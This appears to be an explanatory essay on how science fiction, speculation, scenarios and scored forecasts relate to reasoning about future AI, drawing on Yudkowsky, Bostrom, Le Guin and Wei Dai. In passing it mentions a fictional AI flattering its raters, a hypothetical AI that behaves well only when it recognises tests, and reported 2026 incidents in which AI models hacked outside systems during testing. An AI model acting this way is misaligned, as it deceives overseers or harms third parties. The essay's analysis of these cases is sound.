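# Science Fiction and Speculation as Aids to Reasoning about Future AI

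## What is the difference between science fiction, speculation and forecasting?

Science fiction is fiction about imagined science, technology or societies, often in the future. Speculation and forecasting also deal with the future, and when the subject is artificial intelligence (AI) they share much of their material with novels and films, such as machines that outthink their builders or build better machines. Researchers, officials and companies have to reason about such things before anyone can observe them, and they use forms ranging from stories to tables of probabilities. Readers easily confuse these forms. Some take a novel for a prediction, and some dismiss a careful forecast because it reminds them of a film. The forms differ mainly in what the author claims is true or likely, so a novel can still be good if it gets the future wrong, while a forecaster who is repeatedly wrong has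 failed at the job.

### One idea in six forms

A single idea will do to compare them: that AI systems will take over the research that produces better AI systems.

Fiction is an account of invented events, and its author does not claim that they have happened or will happen. A novelist might have a researcher come to work on a Monday and find that the program she trains has spent the weekend designing its successor, without explaining how. A hard science fiction writer tries to keep the science and engineering consistent with what scientists know, and so would need to explain how long the experiments ran and where the chips and electricity came from. The critic P. Schuyler Miller coined the term "hard science fiction" in 1957. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hard SF*, readers apply it loosely, often to stories with time travel or faster-than-light ships. The economist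 Robin Hanson argues in *The Economics of Science Fiction* that few people in the circle around hard science fiction know much social science, so they combine reasonable physics or computing with laughable economics. For example, a writer who described the chips accurately might still have no idea how the invention would affect wages.

Speculation is reasoning about what might be true beyond what the evidence establishes. Unlike a novelist, a speculator makes a claim, however tentative, that others can dispute. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says some experts believe that AI-driven improvements in AI development will lead to an explosion of capabilities. As it stands, this claim is speculation, but it becomes grounded speculation when the speculator states the assumptions behind it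 (such as how much AI speeds up research and whether a shortage of computing power would hold it back) and ties them to current evidence or established theory.

A thought experiment is an imagined case used to work out what a theory or a set of assumptions implies. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) asks the reader to suppose that the leading AI company fired its entire technical staff. If its technical progress then slowed by less than 25%, she would call AI research fully automated. This gives the vague phrase "fully automated" a measurable meaning, without any company having to try the experiment. Cotra points out that in every major sector so far, removing the humans would have meant a 100% loss; combine harvesters, for example, would sit idle without farmers. She calls her threshold arbitrary, and warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing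 the definition can double or triple the median forecast.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) uses an old example to show how thought experiments can go wrong. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies through, there was no edge, and if it bounces back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it. He concluded that space is infinite, but he had assumed without noticing that anything finite must have an edge, which is false because a circle is finite and has none.

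A scenario is a connected account of one way events could unfold, whether or not its author presents it as likely. Climate researchers distinguish scenarios from predictions. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, defines a scenario in its glossary *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* as a plausible description based on a coherent set of assumptions, and its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes scenarios as alternative images of the future "without ascribed likelihoods". Writers on AI are less strict about this distinction. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) narrate the automation of AI research as "one of many possible futures" but also give predictive accuracy as their goal, so the text falls somewhere between a scenario and a forecast.

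A forecast is a claim about the future that someone can score later, ideally with a date and a probability. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

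### How to score a forecast

Numerical probabilities matter in forecasting because verbal ones are ambiguous. Analysts like phrases such as "distinct possibility", but *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* recounts that when psychologists asked people to translate such phrases into probabilities, their answers varied. A forecast also needs a rule for deciding whether the event has occurred, and the choice of rule can affect the result more than the event itself does.

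In *Wave 2* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a "superforecaster" (someone with a record of highly accurate predictions), explained why he gave only 2% for 2027. A problem counted as solved only once the Clay Institute recognised the solution, and the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

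The usual measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not; lower is better. If the 2027 answer is no, Mayland's 2% scores 0.0004 and the median expert's 10% scores 0.01. For 2030 the stakes are larger. A yes would give Mayland 0.36 and the median expert 0.64, a no would give them 0.16 and 0.04.

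On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of the seven problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). The answer for 2027 will still almost certainly be no because of the two-year wait, so Mayland will score well even though AI had done the mathematics by then. A good score shows that a forecaster judged the question as worded, so readers who care about the underlying event have to check that the wording captures it.

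### What AI can do in late 2026

Hard science fiction and grounded speculation both rely on current knowledge, and in AI that knowledge goes out of date within months. By late 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) write software and find new results in mathematics. James Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, looked for a story from before 2017 that clearly described AI moving this quickly from popular chatbots to mathematical discovery, and found none. AI also speeds up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues infer from this estimate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's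 panel expected the best AI score on a hard programming test to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred, especially superforecasters and the general public.

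Forecasters can at least revise their forecasts when they get new data. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the automation of software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028, and listed the new data behind the change. A novel from 2020 isn't updated this way, so readers who want to reason from it have to account for later developments themselves.

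### Three uses of a story

In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer named Mike wants to understand humour. Two people, Mannie and Wyoh, grade batches of jokes so that he can work out the rule from examples. When they disagree, Mike tends to side with Wyoh, his newest judge. Yu suggests that he may be telling her what she wants to hear.

A researcher could take from this scene the hypothesis that a system that learns from human ratings may learn to please the rater instead of learning what is funny. The hypothesis is precise enough to test on real systems without relying on Heinlein's story.

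The scene is not evidence that AI systems will flatter their users as Mike did, because Heinlein decided what Mike would do. Critics call invented events "fictional evidence" when people use them to support claims about the real world.

The scene can also help communicate a finding. A researcher who has run the experiments and found flattery might tell Mike's story to an audience that would not sit through the statistics. This is harmless as long as the argument rests on the experiments and the audience knows it. In practice, it is hard to keep this use separate from using the story as evidence, because a listener may remember Mike and forget the experiments.

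### How people find an idea and how they justify it

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, which covers how someone comes to think of an idea, from the context of justification, which covers how people test and defend it. The same distinction separates the hypothesis from the evidence in Mike's case. Scholars often associate the terms with Hans Reichenbach, who wrote about them in 1938, but the idea is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* relates that Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton had hoped for methods that would produce a result and justify it in the same steps. In the nineteenth century, more philosophers came to judge a hypothesis by comparing its consequences with observation, regardless of where it came from. Karl Popper made the distinction most sharply. He held that how a new idea occurs to someone, "whether it is a musical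 theme, a dramatic conflict, or a scientific theory", is a question for psychologists, and that logic applies only to testing it.

Many later philosophers find Popper's line too sharp. They argue that people often reason their way to a hypothesis, and that some ways of looking for one are better than others. Norwood R. Hanson argued that when a scientist meets a surprising fact and sees that a certain type of hypothesis would make it unsurprising, the scientist has good reason to work on hypotheses of that type. Critics replied that this reasoning supports too many hypotheses, because several will fit almost any surprising fact. Some philosophers add a stage between discovery and justification, in which researchers develop an idea and work out what it means. Defenders of these accounts still agree that no way of arriving at a hypothesis guarantees that it is correct.

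The disagreement between Popper and his critics matters less for stories than it might seem, because neither side would count Mike's behaviour as evidence when testing a hypothesis. If the critics are right, some fiction may be a better source of ideas than other fiction, and an author who respects the engineering may give researchers fewer absurd ideas to rule out.

### Three positions on fiction

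The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prediction* says that for every correct prediction in science fiction, a dozen were wrong, or right only with some stretching of the facts. Others hold that science fiction writers foresee the future. Hugo Gernsback, who edited early science fiction magazines, wanted writers to depict it accurately, and fans still celebrate hits such as H. G. Wells's tanks and atomic bombs, but a list of hits proves little without a count of the misses.

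The opposite position is that fiction discredits any idea associated with it. Robin Hanson thinks this keeps academics away from the more distant future, because they want to distinguish themselves from the "sloppy wishful thinkers" who seem to dominate the topic. Avoiding the topic may be prudent for a career, but an idea's origin in fiction is not evidence that it is false, just as it is not evidence that it is true.

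A third view is that fiction supplies hypotheses or connections that a thinker had not considered and still has to test. Hanson himself does this when he puts a stock assumption of science fiction, that machines are as intelligent as people, into a simple model of economic growth. In the model, wages rise at first because the machines complement human labour, but can fall later as the machines replace it. Novelists may have suggested the assumption, but the reliability of the conclusion depends on the model.

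### What the writers say

Most science fiction writers explain repeatedly that they are exploring possible futures, not predicting one, as *Pitfalls of Prophecy* (Westfahl, 2009) observes. In the best-known example, a 1976 introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, Ursula K. Le Guin wrote, "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive." She distrusted extrapolation, in which a writer takes a present trend, intensifies it and extends it into the future. She compared this to feeding mice huges doses of a food additive, which almost always gives them cancer; extrapolation leads almost as reliably to the end of liberty or of life. She regarded the future in fiction as a metaphor and presented her own novel as a thought experiment. In making its people androgynous, she was describing something she already saw in humans, not predicting that they would become androgynous.

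Le Guin's account of what novelists do is convincing, and anyone who judges her novel by whether it predicted later events has misread it. But readers may still use a novel for purposes its author didn't have. A researcher can find a hypothesis in Heinlein's Mike even if Heinlein wasn't predicting anything.

Kim Stanley Robinson, another American novelist, only partly agrees with her. In Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, he compares science fiction to a stereoscope, a device that merges two photographs into one image with depth. One picture is an attempt at a possible future, and the other is how the present feels. He also calls the genre a modelling exercise, in which people try out futures to see what each would require of them now. He says this takes "the whole spread of them" rather than a single prediction, since anything from a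 mass extinction to a stable utopia could still follow from the present. He narrows the spread by ruling out what cannot happen and looking for trends with great momentum, and says the rest is guessing.

In the 2010s Robinson applied his stereoscope to AI, considering the "singularity" as both a prediction and a metaphor. This is the idea that AI will soon outstrip human intelligence and take over, which he traced to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981). As a prediction, he thought it ignored many realities of brains, computers and history, and it made him roll his eyes. As a metaphor, he thought it expressed a real fear that science and technology have slipped out of human control. He may well be right about the fear. But a metaphor cannot turn out false, and a reader who takes every warning about AI as a metaphor will never ask whether the literal claim is true. Lifland and colleagues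 have since forecast the year in which part of the singularity prediction would come true.

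## Can a story count as evidence about future AI?

An observation is evidence for a claim if it would probably have been different if the claim were false. A thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature because the mercury would have been lower on a colder day. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that advanced AI could be dangerous, describes evidence in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* as an event "entangled, by links of cause and effect" with what one wants to know about.

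Most plots fail this test, including Heinlein's scene with the computer Mike. A reader can't tell from the scene whether it reflects hard thought about what happens when a machine learns from people's ratings, or whether Heinlein only wanted a charming computer.

### Yudkowsky's objection to fictional evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first reply was about the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. The defence people gave for these comparisons sounded reasonable. A writer had already put work into imagining the future, so they saw no reason to start from nothing, and they did not claim that the films were true.

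Yudkowsky's first answer is that novelists and forecasters do different jobs. An unsure forecaster can divide the probability among several outcomes. A novelist can make the characters ignorant but cannot write "I don't know" about what happens to them, and has to decide every detail, down to the colour of an earring. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero, boarding an alien spacecraft, carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%, with the remaining 5% spread over outcomes too minor to list. Even an author who has weighed the possibilities carefully therefore gives the reader only one of them, without its probability. People then refer to all the story's guesses together by a short name, such as "the Matrix scenario", and they start to feel like a single idea.

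A writer could partly address this by writing several stories with different outcomes, much as Kim Stanley Robinson recommends considering the whole range of futures. But readers still couldn't tell from the stories which outcome is more likely.

The essay next argues that people remember the *Terminator* films as a historical case with a lesson in it. Viewers did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war, so they evidently did not take the films as prophecy. Yet when someone suggests building a very smart AI, people ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if they were discussing the fall of a fourteenth-century Italian city-state.

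Yudkowsky was once in a discussion about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent. Someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has the most advanced technology of anyone in the book but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about real technology from what had happened to a fictional character. He could fairly have replied that Vinge chose to write Tunç that way, which may or may not have reflected Vinge's best forecast.

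This is the most persuasive part of the essay, because it explains how people can go wrong without believing anything false. But Yudkowsky supports it only with anecdotes, which don't show how often people reason this way.

Yudkowsky also argues that remembering a film determines which questions people ask. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, and either answer would have conceded that it would be like a film. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* pictures robot armies and wonders who will win, and is less likely to ask how many different kinds of mind engineers could build or how much depends on the initial conditions. People who have seen the Borg, the cold half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, hear about brain–computer interfaces and ask whether the future will contain Borg. They don't ask how anyone knows that such an interface would make people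 less kind. In his view, the worst damage is that other people's imaginations replace one's own.

Any starting point does some of this, including his. He contrasts the robot armies with a superintelligence that wins by snapping "nanotechnological fingers". That image has its own bias, towards sudden victories by a single machine, and neither image would have prompted anyone in 2007 to ask about chatbots.

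### How much evidence it takes to single out an answer

The complaint about framing rests on arithmetic. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits. An observation that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false provides one bit, which doubles the odds in the claim's favour. *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* uses the example of a lottery with 131,115,985 tickets and a box that always beeps for the winning ticket but beeps for only a quarter of the losing ones. A beep multiplies the odds by four, so it provides two bits, but the box would still beep for about 33 million tickets. Fourteen independent boxes would all have to beep, providing 28 bits, to raise the odds that a ticket was the winner to two to one.

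Yudkowsky treats the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a 100-bit proposition. Its odds at the start are 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, and 2¹⁰⁰ is about a one followed by thirty zeros. With 98 bits of evidence in its favour, the odds become

2⁹⁸ : 2¹⁰⁰ = 1 : 4

which is a probability of 20%. Nine more bits would bring them to 128 to 1, or more than 99%. Nearly all the evidence therefore goes into making the proposition likely enough to be worth asking about. A person who opens a conversation with "Will AIs put us in capsules, yes or no?" treats the capsules as if someone had already gathered those 98 bits.

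*Privileging the Hypothesis*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, applies the idea to a murder in a town of a million people. The police have no clues, and a detective suggests that they consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass. He could have done it, but so could anyone else in town. Suppose two other detectives name their own enemies, one black-haired and one blonde, and a witness says the killer had brown hair. Mortimer has brown hair, so the police conclude that he did it, forgetting all the other brown-haired people nobody named.

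The figure of 100 bits is only an illustration, since nobody has calculated how improbable the plot of *The Matrix* is, and the number would depend heavily on how much of the plot one included. We need very little evidence to take seriously the idea that AI systems will harm some people, but a great deal to take seriously the idea that they will keep people in capsules. The argument therefore counts against specific plots much more than against the general ideas in them. It is still reasonable to ask about a plot, as long as one remembers the many alternatives that no one has filmed.

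### Which futures make good stories

Novels and films are far from a random sample of possible futures, because writers choose plots that people will enjoy. Even a large number of them is therefore not informative in the way a poll is. Bostrom (2002) called the resulting error "good-story bias" in *Existential Risks*, a paper on threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. Such an extinction may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes drive off the robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. People who get their sense of what is realistic from fiction will overrate the probability of the war and dismiss the sudden extinction as far-fetched.

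Bostrom's remedy is to move some probability from dramatic futures to boring ones. He thought this might raise the total probability of an existential disaster, because the neglected futures include disasters that would make dull films. One such disaster, described elsewhere in his paper, involves no villain or battle. Someone tells an AI to solve a mathematical problem, and it complies by turning the solar system into a giant calculator, which kills the person who asked.

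However, he only supposed that the bias exists and did not measure it, so nobody knows how large the correction should be. A reader could overcorrect and decide that an event is unlikely because it would be exciting, even though exciting events such as the Moon landing do happen.

The physicist and novelist John Cramer had discussed the problem from the writer's side twelve years earlier, in an essay on fiction about nanotechnology for the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990). He described nanotechnology as the ability to design and make almost anything from the atomic level up, and listed several "basic incompatibilities between good story telling and accurate prophecy". A story needs conflict and suspense, and a technology that can do almost anything spoils both. The setting has to resemble the present closely enough that readers don't get lost, so writers extend existing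 trends and add few radical changes. Writers also need a small cast to develop characters well, while real revolutions involve thousands of key players.

Cramer then reviewed the novels of the time. Several of the writers had worked around these problems. In *Copernick's Rebellion*, Leo Frankowski made two clever and lucky men responsible for an entire revolution in biotechnology. Jeffrey Carver confined nanotechnology to one secretive faction, so the rest of his fictional civilisation stayed much the same. Vinge's characters in *Marooned in Realtime* were in suspended animation when technology made its great leap, so he never had to describe it. These are sensible solutions for a novelist, but a reader who took them as forecasts would expect only a few people to have powerful new technologies and daily life to change little.

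Cramer's list also includes a limit that matters especially for AI, which is that fictional characters cannot be much more intelligent than their author. A novelist who wants an AI far cleverer than any human has to keep it offstage or let it behave like a clever human, and if the heroes are to win, the AI usually has to blunder. Audiences have therefore seen many superintelligences lose to people, for reasons unrelated to whether people could beat a real one. The need for conflict distorts fiction in the other direction. It is hard to build a film around an AI that does its job well and upsets nobody, so fiction probably exaggerates how often AI systems turn on their makers.

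### What ten likely details add up to

A plot chosen without any bias towards drama would still suffer from having a lot of details. The conjunction rule says that several claims together can never be more probable than any one of them. For two claims,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Suppose a story about AI contains ten details, each 90% likely given that all the earlier ones are true. The probability that all ten are true is

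0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A story with ten independent details, each 90% likely to be right, will still be wrong somewhere about 65% of the time. With twenty such details, the chance that the whole story is right falls to 12%. With ten details at 70% each, it falls to 3%. An ordinary novel has hundreds of details, many of them much less than 70% likely.

Each detail added to a prediction gives it another way to be wrong, but experiments have found that extra detail can make a prediction seem more likely. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky recommends going through a story and asking of each part how anyone knows it. For example, a story might describe a slide into nanotechnological war that begins when China refuses to abide by an arms control agreement. Good evidence that such weapons are possible would not support the story's separate claim that China will be the country to refuse.

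Leaving details out of a prediction makes it more probable. "An AI company loses control of one of its models" is more probable than "an AI company loses control of one of its models because an engineer takes a bribe", since the first claim is true whatever the cause. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Burdensome details*, the details about which a theory makes no claim "can be summed over".

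### Many unlikely routes to one outcome

This summing also limits what anyone can conclude from an improbable plot. Suppose people could lose control of an advanced AI in fifty different ways, each with a 1.5% chance of being the way it happens. A novelist who picks one of them has a 98.5% chance of being wrong, yet the chance that people lose control somehow is 75%. A critic who shows that the bribed engineer is far-fetched has addressed only one of the fifty ways. This is why Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, prefers arguments of the form "A or B or C could happen" to a single scenario.

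Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on this reasoning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose middle part is a story about an AI called Sable that brings about human extinction. On the book's website, in *Resources for Part II*, they say that the story is not a prediction, because each choice they made may seem plausible by itself, but just a few such choices make the whole path very unlikely. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they explain that they set the story in the near future because that was easier to write, and that they expect the real future to contain strange details that no reader would accept in a novel. They call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They base their case on the arguments in the first part of the book.

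Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that ten or a hundred stories ending in ruin might be even more convincing than one. This argument is much weaker, because authors choose their endings, and people who expect ruin would write ruinous ones whether or not they were right. By the standard Yudkowsky set in 2007, all of these stories would be fictional evidence. They could still be useful to a reader looking for the step at which someone might have prevented the disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a similar test when they invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which all goes well. They report that the AI in such stories tends to be unrealistically powerless or unrealistically easy to align, meaning easy to give the goals its makers intend. But their critics dispute how powerful AI would be and how hard it would be to align, so the test will seem decisive only to people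 who already accept the book's arguments.

Adding up routes can also hide an assumption they share. Suppose all fifty routes require an AI with goals its makers did not intend, and the chance of anyone building such an AI is 20%. Then the total cannot exceed 20%, however many plots a writer invents, and the estimate of 1.5% per route was too high. The argument depends much more on this assumption than on the number of stories.

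The arithmetic is easy to misuse in both directions. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which made about 2% overall. Yudkowsky revisited this estimate in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, when Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Trump later won the nomination.

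Yudkowsky's main criticism was that an estimate for a late stage has to assume the candidate has already succeeded at every earlier one. That ought to raise the estimate a great deal, but people seldom raise it enough. They also tend to list stages that a candidate could bypass, and they hesitate to give any stage more than about 80% or 90%. A sceptic can make any outcome look very unlikely by adding enough stages, since ten stages at 50% each give a probability of about one in a thousand, whether the subject is a nomination or an AI catastrophe.

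Some readers objected to his calling this a fallacy. One who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. The objection is fair, because the multiplication is correct and the mistakes are in the numbers people multiply.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that people who add up the probabilities of different routes can make the opposite mistake. If each of the fifty routes really has a 0.5% chance and a worried writer gives it 1.5%, an error of only one percentage point per route raises the total from 25% to 75%.

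### "That is just science fiction"

Some people make the opposite error and reject a claim because it resembles a story. In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that fiction can mislead both people who assume it is true and people who assume it is false. Science fiction authors "aren't anti-prophets" whose words are guaranteed to be wrong. President Roosevelt would have made a serious mistake if he had ignored Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard's 1939 letter about atomic bombs just because H. G. Wells had already put such bombs in a novel. Yudkowsky and Soares advise people to ignore fiction in the vast majority of cases and analyse each technology on its own terms.

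Another reply is that a resemblance to fiction isn't enough to refute a claim about AI, because some of what fiction described has already happened. People who call the long-term risks science fiction often do so to direct attention to present problems, such as biased software or police forces that use algorithms to predict crime, but writers imagined those problems too. In Asimov's story "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), the authorities put a man under house arrest because a computer predicts he will commit murder, and the predicted odds of the crime then go up. In Damon Knight's "Thing of Beauty", also from 1958, a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition and wins. In 2022, a picture made with the AI program Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair.

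This refutes the crude version of the dismissal, but it doesn't show that any particular future risk is real. Writers also imagined teleportation and faster-than-light travel, and engineers are nowhere near building either.

Most people who dismiss a danger as "science fiction" probably mean that nobody has observed it, that it would require several other inventions which also exist only in fiction, and that anyone who finds it credible has probably absorbed that confidence from films. Examples of stories that came true do little to rebut this argument. Answering it requires observations of the danger, or an account of how it could arise using only things known to work.

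The argument that a scenario is only science fiction can also become outdated if the scenario happens. During security tests in 2026, AI models entered real outside systems, as Anthropic described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) and CNN reported of a Meta model in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Anyone who dismissed an AI breaking into other people's computers as a film plot can now study real cases, and will learn more from them than from the films.

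### How far fiction should move a probability

The definition of evidence gives a way to work this out:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the story if the claim is true ÷ chance of the story if the claim is false)

Film studios would make films about robot uprisings whether or not real robots were ever going to rise up, because audiences like them. The films are then almost as likely to exist in one case as in the other, so the ratio of the two chances is close to 1 and the probability of an uprising should stay about where it was (leaving aside stories that inspire people to build what they describe). By the same calculation, the existence of *The Terminator* is no reason to think an AI catastrophe less likely.

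The ratio can be higher if the author is good at picking out truths. *How much can we learn from other people's guesses* gives the example of an imaginary team of economists who find that people whose third-grade teacher was named Margaret earn $1,000 a year more than others. The result is probably a coincidence if the team tested 10,000 such ideas, but if they tested only this one, they presumably had a reason to choose it, and that choice is some evidence. By the essay's rough estimate, even a 10% chance that the team is good at choosing ideas can make a large effect about a hundred times more probable than it first seemed.

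An engineer who writes a single careful story about a failure she expects in her own field is a little like a team of economists that tested one idea. Science fiction as a whole is more like a team that tested 10,000, because writers have produced an enormous number of plots and people remember the ones that were entertaining or happened to come true. Westfahl, an expert on the genre, sees nothing in reading or writing science fiction that gives anyone a special ability to foresee the future. The first team's result is stronger evidence only if the team is honest about what it tested, and anyone can falsely claim to have suspected the answer all along.

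Even the engineer's story should change a reader's estimate only slightly. Suppose a reader thinks some type of AI failure has a 5% chance of happening, and judges that the engineer would be 1.5 times as likely to write about it if the danger were real as if it were not. The odds rise from 1:19 to 1.5:19, and the probability from 5% to about 7%. Readers rarely know enough about a novelist to justify even that much of a change. If the engineer has also published her reasons, readers can judge those directly. The story should then barely change their estimate, because they would otherwise count the same reasons twice.

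## What can a story contribute if it is not evidence?

A novel may bring up a possibility the reader had never considered, even if it provides little evidence about how likely that possibility is. Wei Dai, who designed the digital currency b-money, made this case in a January 2010 reply to Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong. He accepted that fiction can't provide much evidence, but argued that it can provide insight.

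Dai's argument begins with an imaginary reasoner who has already drawn every consequence of what they know. This reasoner would have thought of every possible future and given each one a sensible probability, so a novelist could offer them only entertainment. But real people have limited time and memory, so they overlook most possibilities.

Dai was partly responding to Alex Flint's *When does an insight count as evidence?*, which uses an example from mathematics. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that P = NP, which means roughly that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The question was unsolved at the time. If the answer follows from the axioms of set theory, anyone who knows the axioms already has all the information they need. A perfect reasoner would know the answer immediately, while everyone else would need a proof. A commenter on Flint's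 piece pointed out that the axioms might not settle the question, and thought that insight has to count as evidence for anyone with limited computing power.

Dai's wording is safer because it separates two ways a probability can change. Suppose an engineer notices that an AI system behaves better in tests than it does with customers. She thinks of two explanations, and gives chance 60% and easy test questions 40%. It hasn't occurred to her that the system might recognise tests and behave differently during them. Because she has divided the whole 100% between the first two explanations, no observation can lead her to the third while it is missing from her list.

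She then reads a story about a machine that behaves well only when its makers are watching. She decides the idea deserves 10%, and cuts the others to 54% and 36%. The next day she disguises the tests and the good behaviour disappears, a result she considers ten times as likely under the new explanation as under either of the old ones. The probability of the new explanation becomes

(0.10 × 10) ÷ (0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.53

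The story added the idea to her list of possibilities. She initially gave it a 10% probability based on what she knew about AI systems, not on the story, and the experiment raised that to 53%.

### What Dai took from one novel

Dai's own example was Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017) describes the novel's opening, in which an expedition to a long-lost archive hopes to find information that will make its whole culture wealthy but instead wakes a malignant AI that threatens the galaxy.

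Dai listed six insights he had gained from it, which he said had greatly influenced his life:

- Intelligence may be the ultimate power in the universe.
- A technological singularity is possible.
- A bad singularity is possible.
- People may be able to nudge the future towards a good one.
- Better network security may be one way to do so.
- An online reputation for intelligence and clear thinking can be a source of power, because it may allow someone to change the minds of a few people who will make a crucial difference.

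Nearly all the items on Dai's list are claims that something is possible or may be true, which is as much as a novel can support. The list also leaves out most of the novel. According to *A Finite Future* (2011), Vinge believed in the singularity, so he had to find ways to prevent it in his books in order to keep writing about people having adventures in spaceships. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he made the laws of physics limit intelligence in some parts of the galaxy. The plot depends on this limit, but Dai rightly left it off his list.

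A commenter disputed the point about network security. The commenter wrote that a superintelligence would still win even if the world replaced every computer with one that experts had spent a thousand years making secure. Someone could take it back to the 1940s, before there were other computers to hack, and it would persuade people to build what it needed. The commenter was arguing against an idea from a novel by making up another story, this one involving a government bunker and the Enigma code. We can't learn from either story how much good security would help.

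Sometimes the reader supplies the reasoning as well. Ships in Vinge's novel carry one-time pads, long random keys that make a message unbreakable if nobody uses them twice. In 1995 Dai called this sensible, since people in that universe may not know how much computing power their enemies have and so cannot trust a cipher that enough computing power would break. Hughes (1995) replied in *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep* that he had asked Vinge about this a few months earlier and that Vinge "got lucky on this one", but Dai's reason was good whether or not Vinge had thought of it.

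*LLMs through the eyes of Vinge* (2026) describes identifying with Vinge's characters who grew up thinking with the help of AI and are desperate to get it back. Its writer uses AI at work and notices becoming less able to do things alone. A psychologist could turn this into a hypothesis and test it by comparing people's skills before and after they come to rely on AI.

### Whether serious analysis would do better

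One commenter on Dai's post objected that in a sane world people would get such ideas from serious analysis. The commenter argued that asking what could happen should produce more useful answers than asking which barely plausible setting would make an entertaining story. Another commenter, who had defended fiction as a main source of ideas about things that don't exist yet, largely conceded, but noted that most readers would never have met certain ideas about the future if they had waited for serious studies.

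The objection is right about the ideal, but it doesn't show that people should ignore stories in the meantime. *How can we increase the frequency of rare insights?* observes that recognising a good idea is much easier than coming up with one. The physicist Richard Feynman tried to find out which conditions had led to his insights and found no pattern. If nobody knows how to produce good ideas on demand, it makes sense to collect them wherever they turn up, provided they take little effort to check.

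A better reason for doubt is that fiction may contain few good ideas about AI. A commenter on *Will the future be like 2001, or will it be like A.I.?* who had collected stories about technologies that improve people's minds was surprised by how few useful ideas they contained about the effects. Willison (2023) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who complained that novelists had written for decades about superintelligent machines. As far as Knuth knew, none of them had realised that millions of people would first chat with slightly intelligent machines at almost no cost.

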